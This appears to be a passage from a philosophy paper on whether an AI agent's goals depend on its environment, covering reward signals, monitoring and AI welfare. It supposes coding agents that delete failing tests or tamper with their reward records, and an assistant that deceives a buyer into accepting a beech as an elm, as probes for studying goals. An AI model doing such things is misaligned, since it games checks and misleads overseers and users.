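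A system need not aim at the reward signal that trained it. People learn partly from pleasure, but a father who wants his daughter to be safe wouldn't accept a drug that made him feel as if she were. The same point would hold even if the reward hypothesis were true, which says that we can think of all goals and purposes as the maximisation of a reward signal. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) count this hypothesis among the field's dogmas in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, and *Goals and the Structure of Experience* cites theoretical work suggesting that rewards cannot express every meaningful goal.

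Asking the agent what it wants may not help much. Smith and colleagues point out that we know roughly what drives an animal has, such as feeding and fleeing, but we have no such starting point for language models. When a model only talks, we also have no actions to compare with what it says. An agent that writes software gives us more evidence, since it might say it cares about working programs and then delete the tests its own program fails.

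We could give the agent a chance to rewrite the tests, and another to change the record of its rewards. If it wants working programs, it will presumably do neither. If it wants to pass tests, it will rewrite them but have no reason to touch the record. If it wants reward, it will change the record even when that has no effect on the tests. We should learn a good deal about its goals from these experiments, as long as it doesn't suspect a trap.

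Another agent with the same weights would make the same choices in these experiments if it received the same inputs, even if its developers had trained it differently. So if we only want to know whether the agent would tamper with the record, its weights contain all the information we need about it.

An AI agent's weights might not determine which record of rewards it cares about. Two companies could use the same code and data and end up with identical weights, while each keeps its rewards on its own server. If the agents want to increase the reward that trained them, each wants the number on its own company's server to go up. If their connections were switched, each would tamper with the other company's record and mistakenly believe that it had succeeded.

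Training history could explain this difference, but like the history of natural selection, it doesn't solve the distality problem, because working programs, passed tests and reward signals nearly always occurred together. Butlin's account suggests that the goal is reward, since reinforcement learning preserves whatever leads to more of it. On that view, the CoinRun agents that ran past the coin failed to achieve their goal. Someone who judges by behaviour can agree about where the agents would run in any level, but will say that they had a different goal and achieved it.

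### Whether externalism matters for safety

That agreement suggests that people who want AI to be safe can ignore externalism. An agent's internal states and its environment together determine what it will do, or at least how likely each action is. To stop the house buyers' agents from overspending, we need to know which bank accounts they can access. We can find that out without deciding what makes an agent's goal about one house rather than another.

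Rajcic and Søgaard go further and propose monitoring AI systems without attributing goals to them. They would run agents in realistic simulations and watch how their behaviour develops. They recognise that people may later use agents in ways that nobody has simulated. Attributing goals is useful in such cases, because if we know that an agent is trying to pass tests, we can guess what it will do with a kind of test it has never seen.

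List's further reason for attributing goals is that they may explain an agent's behaviour better than a description of its algorithm would. But as with Oscar's reaching for his glass, a narrow goal, one that internal duplicates share, would explain the behaviour just as well. So the usefulness of goals in explanation doesn't show that externalism matters.

The situation is different if an AI system has to learn what people want. Suppose a man who, like Putnam, can't tell an elm from a beech asks an assistant to order him an elm. The assistant correctly predicts that he would be just as pleased with a beech, which is cheaper, and would never notice the difference. Even if the assistant could predict everything he would ever do, it would still have to find out which tree his word "elm" refers to before it could tell whether a beech was what he wanted. If Putnam is right, that depends on people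 who can tell the trees apart.

Predicting how the man would react if he learned what had happened is not enough. He would probably complain, but his reaction would depend on how he learned it. A persuasive assistant might convince him that a beech is a kind of elm. To count that as deceiving him rather than informing him, the assistant must already take "elm" to refer to elms.

Internalists can agree that the assistant should order an elm. They might say that the man and his internal duplicates all want whatever tree their local experts call an "elm". The assistant would still have to consult the experts. So it needs to know what would satisfy the man's desire in his actual surroundings, whether or not the desire also has narrow content.

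The same problem can affect the assistant's training. If its reward comes from ratings by customers who can't tell the trees apart, it gets the same reward for a beech as for an elm. Somebody has to check the trees to teach it the difference.

What a desire is about could also matter for the welfare of AI systems. According to one theory of wellbeing that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini consider, someone's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants. Suppose the Smallville program never simulated the Valentine's Day party and just added a report to the organiser's file that everybody had enjoyed it. The organiser would then behave exactly as if the party had been simulated. If it wanted its neighbours to come to a party, it didn't get what it wanted, but we couldn't discover that by predicting its behaviour.
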